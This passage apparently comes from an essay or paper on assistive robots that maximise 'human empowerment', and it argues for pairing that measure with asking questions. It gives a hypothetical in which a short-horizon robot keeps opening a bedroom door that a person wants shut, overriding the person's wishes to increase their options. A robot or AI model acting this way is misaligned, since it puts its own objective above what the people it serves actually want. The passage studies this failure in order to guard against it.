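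Finally, empowerment counts options whether or not anyone wants them. A person who likes to sleep with the bedroom door shut can reach more places in the next few seconds if it is open, so a robot with a short horizon might keep opening it. One question would settle the matter, which is a good reason to combine the two measures. Human empowerment gives the robot a default for people whose wishes it does not yet know, and the robot can ask questions to find out when that default is wrong. Even with both measures, the robot needs limits on what it may do before it has asked and on what it may do to people it never asks.
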